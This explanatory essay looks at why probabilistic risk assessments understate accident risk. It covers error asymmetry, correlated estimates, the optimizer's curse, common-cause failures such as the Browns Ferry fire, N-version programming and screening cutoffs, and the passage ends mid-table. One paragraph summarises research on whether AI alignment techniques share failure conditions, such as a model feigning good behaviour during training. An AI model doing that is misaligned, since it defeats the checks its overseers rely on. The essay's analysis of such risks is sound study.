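### One very large error on a long list

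Now suppose that the analyst of the example plant has no general bias and gets most paths exactly right, but that each of the ten paths has a 5 per cent chance of having a true probability 100 times the reported one. This happens if one of the two safeguards on a path does not work at all, because its failure probability is then 1 instead of 0.01.

The chance that all ten estimates are right is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. The other possibilities are much worse:

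| Paths that are 100 times too low | Chance | True total per year | Compared with the reported 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.0001 | The same |
| One | 32% | 0.00109 | 10.9 times |
| Two | 7% | 0.00208 | 20.8 times |
| Three or more | 1% | 0.00307 or more | At least 30.7 times |

The average for each path is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 times the reported figure, so the average total is also about six times the reported total. The analyst's number is probably right, and it is the single most likely value, but it is far below the average. Someone planning for a hundred different plants, each with an analysis of this quality, should therefore expect about six accidents a century instead of one.

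When the estimate for one path is wrong, that path alone makes up 92 per cent of the true total. If the estimates for the other nine were all ten per cent too high or too low, the total would change by less than 1 per cent.

The analyst can ignore the chance of a gross error only if it is very small. If each path has a probability q of such an error, the average total is 1 + 99q times the reported one. To keep the excess below 10 per cent, q must be about 0.1 per cent or less, so the analyst must avoid a gross error at least 999 times in 1,000, a level of reliability that few people can show they have.

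A longer list of paths is almost certain to include at least one badly wrong estimate. With 100 paths, the chance that every estimate is right falls from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent. But if the paths are equally likely, each is now a smaller share of the total, so if one estimate is 100 times too low, the true total is only about double the reported one. The average true total is still about six times the reported one, but it varies less, with about a 93 per cent chance of being between roughly three and ten times the reported total.

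Real paths differ widely in likelihood, and many, like the cut sets with the relay in Jahanian's example, contribute so little that even a large error in their estimates barely changes the total. The errors that matter are large enough to make a path one of the main contributors. If a path is reported at a thousandth of the total, its estimate must be about a thousand times too low for the correction to double the total. An error that large is unlikely for any particular path, but a model of a plant can contain thousands of such paths.

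### Do the errors cancel?

Analysts also overestimate the probability of some paths. Within a single path, errors about safeguards sometimes cancel. If one of two safeguards fails three times as often as believed and the other a third as often, the product of their estimated failure probabilities is still correct.

Errors on different paths do not cancel evenly, because an underestimate can be far larger than an overestimate. Overestimating a path's accident frequency can inflate the total by no more than the estimate for that path. At the example plant that is 0.00001 a year, or 10 per cent of the total, even if the accident is impossible. But if neither safeguard on a path works, the path leads to an accident as often as its initiating event occurs, which is 0.1 times a year, or 10,000 times the estimate.

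Suppose every path is equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high, which is as balanced as an analyst could hope for. The average true frequency of a path is then

(10 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 5.05 times the estimate,

and so the average true total is also about five times the reported one. The true total is below the reported one only if all ten paths are overestimates, and the chance of that is one in 1,024. A single underestimate contributes 0.0001 a year by itself, which already equals the whole reported total.

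The argument that errors cancel holds up better when the errors are small. If each path's true value is equally likely to be twice or half its estimate, the true total averages only 1.25 times the reported one, which few people would mind in a PRA. With errors of a factor of three, it averages 1.67 times. Whether analysts can rely on cancellation therefore depends on how large the errors are, and for rare accidents they usually have little evidence of the size.

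A better version of the reply is that the analyst should have reported averages to begin with. If a path's true frequency is equally likely to be 0.000001 or 0.0001, the right figure to enter is the average, 0.0000505. An analyst who does this for every path gets a total that is correct on average. American regulators do ask for averages. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains that most of the limits that analysts compare their results with apply to the mean. It cites a 1997 NRC staff paper which found that the mean in a typical PRA lies at around the 70th to 80th percentile of the uncertainty range, above most of the values the analyst considers plausible.

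Analysts commonly describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the rate by the same factor. In this distribution, a mean at the 70th percentile is about 1.7 times the middle value, and a mean at the 80th is about four times. A careful PRA therefore already corrects for part of the imbalance by using the mean, and quoting the middle value as "the" risk removes that correction.

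Reporting the mean works only if the spread is as wide as the analyst's real errors. An analyst who is sometimes wrong by a factor of 100 but enters a spread of a factor of three in each direction will report a mean only slightly above the middle value and still far too low.

### When two estimates are wrong together

The averages in the last two examples hold whether or not the errors on different paths are connected, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. But if the estimates for two safeguards on the same path tend to be wrong in the same direction, the product of their average failure probabilities is lower than the average of the product.

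This happens whenever an analyst estimates two similar parts from the same records. If the records make one valve look too good, they make the other look too good as well. Apostolakis and Kaplan described the problem in 1981, and Drouin and colleagues call it the state-of-knowledge correlation. For two safeguards with the same uncertain failure probability p, the size of the error follows from the definition of the variance, which measures how widely the possible values are spread:

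average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

For the valve type described earlier, whose failure probability is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019, the average is 0.01 and the variance is 0.000081. The variance alone raises the probability that both valves fail to 1.81 times the square of the average. With three such valves in a row the factor is 3.4, and with four it is 6.5. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the whole type is bad, which the analyst overlooks by using 0.01 for each valve.

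The calculation is the same even if the valves do not influence each other and stick at different times for unrelated reasons, because the same gap in the analyst's knowledge affects the estimates for both. Safeguards that physically fail together are a separate problem, and allowing for one problem in a model does not account for the other.

Drouin and colleagues use Apostolakis and Kaplan's data to work through a case in which a system fails if two motor-operated valves both fail to open. Squaring the average failure probability of one valve, 0.0015, gives about 0.0000023, but the correct average for the pair is 0.000006, 2.7 times as much. Ignoring the connection between the valves' failure probabilities also makes the variance of the result about 50 times too small, so the uncertainty range, measured by the standard deviation, is about seven times too narrow.

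The range can be too narrow even when the similar parts are on different paths. Suppose all 20 safeguards at the example plant use the valve type above. The true total is then either 0.000001 or 0.000361 a year. An analyst who treats the 20 valves as separate unknowns will find that good and bad ones mostly average out, and will report a range in the middle that excludes both totals, or at least makes them look very unlikely.

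Kaplan (1981), in *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, argued that analysts should replace uncertain numbers with probability distributions and do the arithmetic on those. That is necessary here, but the computer must also draw a single value for the valve type in each run and use it for every valve of that type. Drouin and colleagues prefer this to trying to show that the effect is negligible, which they say can take as much work as including it.

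The software can also discard a cut set before the analyst corrects its estimate. A large model has so many cut sets that the software drops those below some threshold, for example one in a billion a year. A cut set with two similar valves might come out at 0.6 in a billion if the analyst ignores the connection and 1.1 in a billion after the correction, so it would be lost if the software applied the threshold first. Losing one such cut set would not matter for a total of 0.0001, but Drouin and colleagues expect the problem to become more important for future plants with much lower estimates. Those plants will also have less operating history, so their failure rates will be more uncertain, and a larger variance makes the effect stronger.

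### Choosing the design that looks safest

Even an analyst whose estimates are correct on average will tend to underestimate the risk of the design the owner chooses. Suppose an owner compares five designs, each with a true accident rate of 0.0001 a year. Each estimate is independent and equally likely to come out at 0.00001 or 0.00019, so the estimates are correct on average. The owner picks the design with the lowest estimate. There is a 97 per cent chance that at least one estimate comes out at 0.00001, in which case the owner builds a plant ten times more dangerous than the figure in its application implies.

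Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that choosing among estimates produces it even when the estimates are unbiased. They wrote about business decisions, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives the result for a cost to be minimized, which is closer to the case of risk. The lowest estimated cost is on average below the true cost of the option chosen. Similarly, in the winner's curse in auctions, the contractor who wins with the lowest bid is often the one who most underestimated the work.

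The size of the effect depends on how different the options really are. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. A simulation mistake made the disappointment in their paper fade too quickly as the options moved apart. A consultant, Tim Nieman, noticed it, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction:

| Gap between the options' true values | Chance of choosing the best one | Average disappointment, as first published | Corrected |
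|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

If one design is clearly safer than the others, the owner will choose it and the estimate will be about right. The optimizer's curse is strongest when the designs are hard to tell apart, and it grows with the number of designs. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, the average disappointment with 30 equal options is about twice the standard deviation of the estimates.

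The choice itself may be sound. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, stresses that the problem is the naive estimate of the chosen option's value. When the five designs are equally dangerous, the owner loses nothing by picking the one with the lowest estimate, but should not believe the estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with choosing among treatments in randomized experiments, likewise finds that someone who only wants to pick the best treatment needs a different correction from someone who also wants to know how well it works. A safety regulator usually wants to know both which design is safest and how safe it is.

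The blog post also describes a version with many small decisions, which is how engineers design a plant. Suppose that for each of the 20 safeguards the engineers compare two products that both fail once in 100 demands, and that the estimate for each product is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.015. If they choose the product with the lower estimate, the chosen estimates average 0.0075. With two safeguards on each path, the total is about 0.000056 instead of 0.0001. The estimate for each safeguard is a quarter too low on average, but the total is nearly half too low, because underestimates caused by these choices multiply along the path as other underestimates do.

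Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. This moves surprising estimates towards more typical values, with the least certain ones moving furthest. Suppose similar designs have typically had a frequency of 0.0001. A new design is estimated at 0.00001, but the evidence is so weak that the analyst moves the figure halfway back on a scale of powers of ten, to about 0.00003. A rival design is estimated at 0.00002 from a long test record, so the analyst moves it only a tenth of the way, to about 0.000023, which now makes it the better choice.

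It is hard to know what is typical. One reader of the online essay objected that it was not obvious which starting assumption to use, and for a new kind of plant there may be no good answer. A second estimate by people who have not seen the first can help, because the owner did not choose the design based on that estimate. It helps less if both teams use the same failure data and fault trees. In particular, a design can look safest because the analyst missed its worst failure path, and a second team may miss it too.

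The same kind of selection can happen after the owner has settled on a design. Owners have more reason to question high estimates than low ones, because high estimates can lead to expensive changes. Suppose the estimates for five of the example plant's paths are ten times too high and those for the other five are ten times too low. The reported total is 0.0001, and the true total is 0.000505. The owner pays for a thorough review of the five overestimates, and the analyst correctly reduces each from 0.00001 to 0.000001. The reported total falls to 0.000055. Each correction made a path's estimate more accurate, but the total went from about five times too low to about nine times too low.

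## Safeguards that fail together

The estimate for each path at the example plant assumes that its two safeguards fail independently. If they do not, the analyst has to multiply by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed.

Suppose the two safeguards on a path are a main pump and a backup pump, and each fails once in 100 demands. When the main pump has failed, however, the backup fails one time in ten. The path then leads to an accident

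0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year,

ten times the estimate. The analyst has the right failure rate for each pump and still gets the wrong answer for the pair.

The backup is more likely to fail in these cases because the main pump's failure is evidence about conditions at the plant. A pump that has just failed is more likely than usual to be in a flooded basement, or to have been serviced by a mechanic who fitted the wrong part. The backup may be in the same basement or have been serviced by the same mechanic. Separate tests of the two pumps can't reveal the problem because they measure only how often each pump fails, not how often both fail at once.

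### A shared cause is a missing path

Suppose a flood has filled the basement on one in every 1,000 occasions when the plant needs the pumps, and the water disables both. On the other 999 occasions each pump fails 0.9 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Each pump still fails almost exactly once in 100 demands overall, but the chance that both fail is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108

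instead of 0.0001. More than 90 per cent of that comes from the flood.

The analyst's event tree includes the path in which a disturbance occurs and the two pumps break down separately, but omits the path in which a disturbance occurs while the basement is flooded. The omitted path needs only one unlikely event besides the disturbance, so it leads to an accident 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 times a year, as often as the analyst expects from all ten listed paths together. If the safeguards on every path have a shared cause of failure like this one, the true total is 0.00108 accidents a year, nearly eleven times the reported figure. An analyst can therefore list every combination of broken parts and still have a completeness below 10 per cent.

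The risk is even higher if the shared cause also produces the disturbance. If a flood that comes once in 1,000 years both forces the reactor to shut down and disables the pumps, no safeguard is left to prevent an accident, so the accident happens as often as the flood.

A careful fault tree will show some of these connections. *Fault Tree Analysis*, by Ruijters and Stoelinga, gives the example of a computer that can run on either of two processors, both fed by one power supply. The supply's failure appears twice in the tree, once under each processor, but it is a single event and so forms a minimal cut set by itself. If the supply fails once in 100 demands, an analyst who mistakenly draws two independent supplies will put the chance of losing power to both processors at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

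A safeguard and its backup can also fail together from causes that don't appear on any wiring diagram. The NRC's *Issue 172 Multiple System Responses Program* mentions manufacturing errors that affect both, and mistakes in installation, maintenance or testing that workers repeat on each.

### The beta-factor model

Analysts can allow for shared causes without naming them. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable every unit in the group, and the remaining failures are independent. If each of n units fails with probability p, then

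chance that all n fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both units fail is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, the same as for the pumps in the basement.

| Number of units | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

Adding a third pump lowers the chance that all the pumps fail together by about 7 per cent, while an analyst who assumed independence would expect a 99 per cent reduction. Reducing β lowers that chance far more. If the owner moves the backup pump to another building and β falls to 0.02, the two pumps fail together about 0.0003 of the time, a 73 per cent reduction without a third pump.

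Shared failures cause more joint failures than independent ones do roughly when β is larger than p. A β of 1 per cent is therefore enough to double the chance of a joint failure for pumps that fail once in 100 demands, and 0.1 per cent is enough for pumps that fail once in 1,000. For the same β, assuming independence produces a larger error when the pumps are more reliable. If β is 10 per cent, the assumption underestimates the chance of a joint failure by a factor of eleven for pumps that fail once in 100 demands and by a factor of about a hundred for pumps that fail once in 1,000.

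Estimating β is hard because joint failures are rare. Two pumps with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1 have a 72 per cent chance of never failing together in 300 joint tests, so a clean record is weak evidence of independence. The model is also crude because it assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group. If a real cause disables only two pumps out of three, the third pump adds more protection than the table implies.

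### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing a hole in a wall. They had opened it to run extra cables between the Unit 1 reactor building and the cable spreading room, which lies beneath the control room that Units 1 and 2 share. The NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), issued twelve days later, reports that the workers had plugged the hole with a highly combustible temporary material, which caught fire when they held a candle to it to check for air leaks.

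The plant deliberately kept the air pressure slightly higher in the cable room, so the draught drew the fire through the hole. On the workers' side, the fire extended only a few feet from the wall. The workers tried to put it out there and apparently did not realize that it was spreading through the cables on the other side.

The fire burned for about seven and a half hours. According to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), it disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's, and went out only when people used water hoses instead of portable carbon dioxide extinguishers. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says in *40th anniversary of Browns Ferry fire* that the fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of which were vital for shutting the reactors down safely.

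The plant had two safety "trains", duplicate sets of equipment meant to back each other up. NEI Magazine reports that circuits in both failed, which was "unexpected". The fire also caused lights on the control panels to give false readings. This weakened the human safeguard too, because the operators had to work out what to do from unreliable instruments.

They cooled the Unit 1 reactor, which escaped damage, with equipment not intended for such an emergency. They opened relief valves by hand to lower the pressure in the reactor until a condensate booster pump, part of the plant's ordinary water circuit, could push water in. An NRC event tree of the accident shows that the relief valves later failed closed and cut off this supply until workers repaired them.

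An analyst who multiplied separate failure probabilities for the cooling systems would have calculated a tiny probability that they would all fail. Adding another cooling system would have lowered that estimate further, but would not have helped in the fire if its cables ran through the same space. As Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, a common cause can defeat multiple barriers.

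Regulators had considered fire before the Browns Ferry accident. The NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) records that the AEC adopted a fire-protection rule in 1971, and that a regulatory guide on keeping electrical systems physically independent followed in February 1974, a year before the accident. But the plant's construction permit dated from 1966, before either existed. Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) wrote in the NRC's own review, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, that many things that seemed evident afterwards had not been evident before. On this evidence, the fire was partly an underestimated failure path and partly an unlisted one. Engineers knew in general that fire could defeat separate systems, but they did not expect one fire at this plant to reach both trains.

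### Do different designs fail independently?

Two identical pumps share any defect in their design, so a natural remedy is to buy two different ones. Software is a good test of this idea, because copies of a program contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs. In N-version programming, several people write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few fairly reliable programs make an extremely reliable system.

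In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a test of that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 test cases. They ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

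The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with an expected number below one.

A program's conditional probability of failure, given that another program has failed on the same input, can be far higher than its unconditional probability. A program from Irvine failed on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs overall, but it failed on all 323 inputs on which a program from Virginia failed.

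The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The students gave "surprisingly similar" answers when the researchers asked which parts of the task had been hardest. The difficulty of the problem was thus a shared cause of faults that keeping the programmers apart could not remove.

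The strongest critic was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method. He and his former students argued that a more disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that the critics had tested for independence in their own experiment. The critics had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had run a similar test on programs from a process much like the one the critics recommended, and it also found that failures were not independent.

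That is good evidence against blaming the result on careless students. But the students' programs had at most about 1,000 lines, so the result does not establish how strongly failures are correlated in large commercial programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they had set. The dispute continued, and Cai, Lyu (who had been one of the critics) and Vouk still call fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

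Diversity did help, as groups of three programs had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about 18 times lower than that of a single program. But if the programs had failed independently, a majority vote would have had a failure rate of about 0.000001, more than 600 times lower than that of a single program. Assuming independence would therefore have made the system look about 40 times safer than it was.

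Engineers also cannot simply test a critical system until they are sure it is reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that software versions fail independently at the very high levels of reliability these systems need. Interest in N-version programming has nevertheless revived because language models have made extra versions cheap to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

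In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether techniques for keeping AI systems safe share failure conditions. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion if independent, but one time in ten if perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that feigns good behaviour during training. Training a model on people's ratings, on another AI's ratings, or under a weaker system's supervision is easy to adopt, but all three techniques are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Debate between two AIs and direct changes to a model's internal representations share only one clear vulnerability, so they might complement each other if developers can combine them. Dung and Mai reasoned from published research and call their judgements exploratory.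 Their table gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate.

### What risk assessments already include

Practitioners can fairly reply that Rasmussen's team counted common causes in 1975 and that analysts have modelled them explicitly ever since. The beta-factor model even covers some causes that nobody has thought of. When analysts estimate β from past joint failures, they include failures of every origin and do not need to predict the cause of the next one.

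Leaving out this step can change a practical decision. Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, studied a proposal to let a reactor's cooling-water pumps stay out of service for up to 100 hours instead of 25. A model that omitted two joint pump failures understated the resulting increase in core damage frequency "by a great amount", although standard importance measures had ranked both failures relatively low. They presumably mattered so much here because a plant with one pump out for repair depends more heavily on the others.

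The reply does not cover connections that nobody has recorded. Analysts normally estimate β for a group of similar units, such as the pumps in one system, from reports of such units failing together. They do not usually have a β for a pump, a relief valve and a warning light, so unless somebody adds the connection between those parts to the model, the software multiplies their failure probabilities as if they were independent. At Browns Ferry the connection was a set of cables and a hole in a wall. After the fire, analysts could add burning cables to their models, but a different connection of the same kind will not appear in the records until it causes trouble. New equipment has no record of joint failures at all, so the analyst has to use a β from older equipment, whose joint failures may have different causes.

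Explicit modelling therefore corrects much of the error for similar units in one system, where the records are best. For different systems, the result still depends on whether someone noticed what the systems have in common.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

People make the same mistake outside engineering when they split an outcome into steps and multiply their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each. Since 0.5⁶ is about 0.016, he put Trump's chances at 2 per cent.

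By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's later admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

The six stages were like six safeguards against a Trump nomination, and unexpected popularity with voters could defeat all of them. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with an 80 per cent chance at every stage, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance. The average chance at each stage is 50 per cent, as in Silver's forecast. But the chance of passing all six is

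0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ = 0.13,

or 13 per cent, eight times the product of the averages. A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong, and so has about a 64 per cent chance of passing the remaining two.

Forecasters who know they should use conditional probabilities can still get them wrong. Arbital suggests that people who imagine four surprising successes change their minds less than people who see them happen. Forecasters may also overlook other routes to the outcome. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the sixth. Because people tend to assign middling probabilities to each stage, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

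Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that people should avoid the method altogether. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, so the fault lies in the estimates. A single surprise also does not show that a forecast of 2 per cent was unreasonable, and Arbital concedes that a low figure for Trump may have been justified in advance.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) responded to Yudkowsky, who had called his estimate of the chance that cryonics would work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. He replied that he had made every estimate conditional on the earlier steps, saw only one realistic route to revival, and had wanted the answer to be high. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding and update fully on that. But he thought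 two examples were too few to condemn a method that businesses use all the time to estimate, step by step, how many people will end up as customers. In his view, this works much better for them than guessing the final figure directly.

The business example supports the method when data exist for every step. A company can measure each step among the people who completed the previous ones, so its figures are already conditional. Silver had no comparable record of candidates like Trump, and an analyst rarely has a record of how backup pumps behave after the main pump has failed.

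*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that splitting an outcome into alternatives can produce the opposite error. Suppose somebody lists 20 independent ways for a project to fail and gives each a 5 per cent chance, when the true figure for each is 1 per cent. They would estimate a 64 per cent chance of failure, when the true chance is 18 per cent. A PRA multiplies probabilities along each path and adds the results across paths, so an analyst can make both errors in the same model.

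## How analysts search for failure paths and where the search stops

Analysts search for failure paths by asking the same questions about every part of a plant. One common method, the master logic diagram, starts from the accident and works back to its causes. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the parts, and the hazard and operability study starts from departures from normal operation. Analysts miss some paths even when they use all three methods. They exclude others later, when they set the boundary of the study, rule out events that seem too rare, or let the software delete the least likely cut sets.

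### Working back from the accident

A master logic diagram resembles a fault tree without numbers. The analyst writes the accident at the top, for instance "radioactive material escapes", and asks where the material could come from: the reactor core or somewhere else, such as a pool of used fuel. The core releases most of its radioactivity only if the fuel overheats, which happens when the fuel produces too much heat or the plant removes too little. The plant removes too little if it loses its coolant, the coolant stops flowing, or the coolant has nowhere to deliver its heat. The analyst keeps dividing until each branch ends in a group of initiating events, such as breaks in a particular kind of pipe, and then draws an event tree for each group.

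The diagram's upper levels can be logically complete, because fuel can overheat only if too much heat comes in or too little goes out. At the bottom, the analyst has to list the actual events that could stop the coolant flowing, and cannot use logic to tell when that list is finished. The diagram also sorts events by the function they disturb, which works best for events that disturb only one. An analyst might enter a fire that stops the main pumps as a loss of flow, next to an ordinary pump failure, and overlook that it also burned the backup's cables.

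### Going through the parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every component and every way it can fail. A relief valve, for example, can fail to open, fail to close again, leak, or open when it should stay shut. For each failure mode, the analyst records its effect on the plant, how operators would notice it, and how serious the result would be. In many versions, the analyst also scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first.

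This covers single failures thoroughly, but it normally assumes that everything else works, because combinations quickly become too numerous to list. A plant with 1,000 failure modes needs 1,000 rows in the table, but it has 499,500 pairs of failure modes and about 166 million groups of three. At the example plant, every accident requires a disturbance and two failed safeguards, so a table of single failures would contain no accidents.

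A fault tree can combine the rows later, but only the rows that somebody wrote. The table also has no place for accidents in which every part works as designed. For example, an automatic valve may close as it should and cut off the plant's only remaining water.

### Looking for deviations

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team of people who design, run and maintain the plant divides a drawing of the pipework into sections. For each section, the team writes down what should happen, such as a pump delivering petrol to a tank at a set rate until the tank is nearly full. They then combine guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and level.

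"More level" means that the tank overfills, as at Buncefield. The team asks what could cause that, what would follow and what would prevent it, and notes any change the plant needs. With 40 sections, five quantities and seven guide words, there are 1,400 combinations, although some make no sense. The guide words make overfilling hard to forget, but the team still has to think of the causes, and may do that poorly after working through a thousand combinations.

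A HAZOP team usually considers one deviation in one section at a time, so it can miss an accident that needs two modest deviations in different places. It can also miss hazards that depend on location, because the piping drawing it works from shows which pipe connects to which pump but not that two pumps on separate sheets stand in the same basement. At Browns Ferry the important fact was where the cables ran, which a piping drawing would not have shown.

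### The boundary of the study

Before the search begins, someone has to decide what the study will cover. In *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2016), Siu, Compton and colleagues at the NRC reviewed what the 2011 Fukushima accident implied for risk assessment. (PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.) They distinguished "reminders", where existing methods would probably have been adequate if analysts had used them properly, from "challenges", where the methods were not ready for routine use.

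Many analysts around the world concentrated on events that begin inside the plant, and often left out earthquakes, floods and other external hazards. Analysts had known since the early days of PRA that these hazards could matter, and floods had affected the Blayais plant in France in 1999 and the Madras plant in India in 2004. Even so, Siu and colleagues write that external floods "were generally discounted prior to Fukushima". They also warn against dismissing lessons from plants of other designs or in other countries.

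Most studies also stop at a single reactor. Suppose two neighbouring reactors each have a core damage frequency of 0.0001 a year, and half of that comes from a flood that would damage both cores. Separate studies can get both frequencies exactly right, but an analyst who multiplies them will expect both cores to be damaged in the same year only once in 100 million years. The flood alone would damage both once in 20,000 years.

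A study of one reactor may also count on a spare generator or extra staff from the other, where people would be dealing with their own emergency. Damage can also spread between reactors. At Fukushima, an explosion at one reactor damaged a power connection that workers had completed at its neighbour only minutes earlier. Siu and colleagues list such interactions among the challenges for risk assessment.

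Analysts also have difficulty anticipating errors of commission, in which an operator does something harmful instead of failing to do something useful. They can list possible omissions by going through the steps of the written procedure, but they have no such list of everything else an operator might do. Siu and colleagues were particularly concerned about operators who deliberately disable a safety system. An event tree usually shows whether a safeguard starts and keeps running, so it won't include an operator switching off a working one unless the analyst adds that action.

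Analysts can widen the model's boundary, as they have begun to do for external hazards since Fukushima, but this adds parts that they understand less well. NRC and EPRI's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) collected 133 sources of uncertainty in assessments of fires, earthquakes, shutdown conditions and releases after core damage. Thirty-seven years after the cable fire at Browns Ferry, one highly ranked item was the need to trace the cables that a fire could damage.

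The workshop report describes 78 of these sources in detail and classifies only six as matters of completeness. This low count is weak evidence that omissions are a small problem, because the experts could classify only omissions they knew about.

### Events judged too rare

Inside the boundary, analysts still have too many possible events to model them all. They screen the list first, removing those that seem too rare or too harmless to affect the total. This is sensible if the estimates behind it are sound and the removed events are few. If an analyst of the example plant removes 100 events, each of which would cause an accident once in a million years, together they come to

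100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 a year,

as much as the whole reported total. Each decision was reasonable by itself.

Screening also means judging an event before anyone has studied it closely. An analyst may screen out flooding because the plant stands above the highest likely water level, and so never learn that a drain leads into the pump room. Siu and colleagues list avoiding premature screening as a reminder, so they treat it more as a matter of diligence than of missing technique.

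They also criticize the habit of thinking only about the most extreme events. Suppose water comes over a plant's flood wall once in 10,000 years and always destroys the pumps. A lower flood comes once in 100 years, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a seal around a pipe through the wall is missing. If that also floods the pumps, the lower flood destroys them

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 times a year,

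five times as often as the extreme flood. An analyst who screens out every flood lower than the wall will discard the larger risk.

Something like this happened at the Onagawa plant in Japan in 2011. The tsunami did not rise above the level of the site, but water surged past a barrier and caused significant flooding. The NRC later had American plants inspect their flood defences, and inspectors found faulty seals and flow paths that nobody had analysed. According to Siu and colleagues, these findings showed that floods well below the level a plant was designed for could contribute significant risk.

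### Cut sets below the cutoff

The last deletion happens inside the computer, when the software drops the cut sets below its numerical cutoff. Analysts call this truncation.

Suppose the analyst models the example plant in more detail. Each safeguard still fails once in 100 demands. Half of those failures come from one main fault, with a probability of 0.005, and the other half from 100 minor faults, with a probability of 0.00005 each. Any fault in the first safeguard can combine with any fault in the second, so each path now has 101 × 101 = 10,201 cut sets instead of one.

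| Faults in the two safeguards | Cut sets per path | Frequency of each per year | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main and main | 1 | 0.0000025 | 0.0000025 |
| Main and minor | 200 | 0.000000025 | 0.000005 |
| Minor and minor | 10,000 | 0.00000000025 | 0.0000025 |
| Whole path | 10,201 | | 0.00001 |

The path is as likely as before, and the ten paths together still come to 0.0001 a year. What the analyst reports depends on the cutoff:

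| Software deletes cut sets below | Reported total per year | Share of true total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.000025 | 25% |
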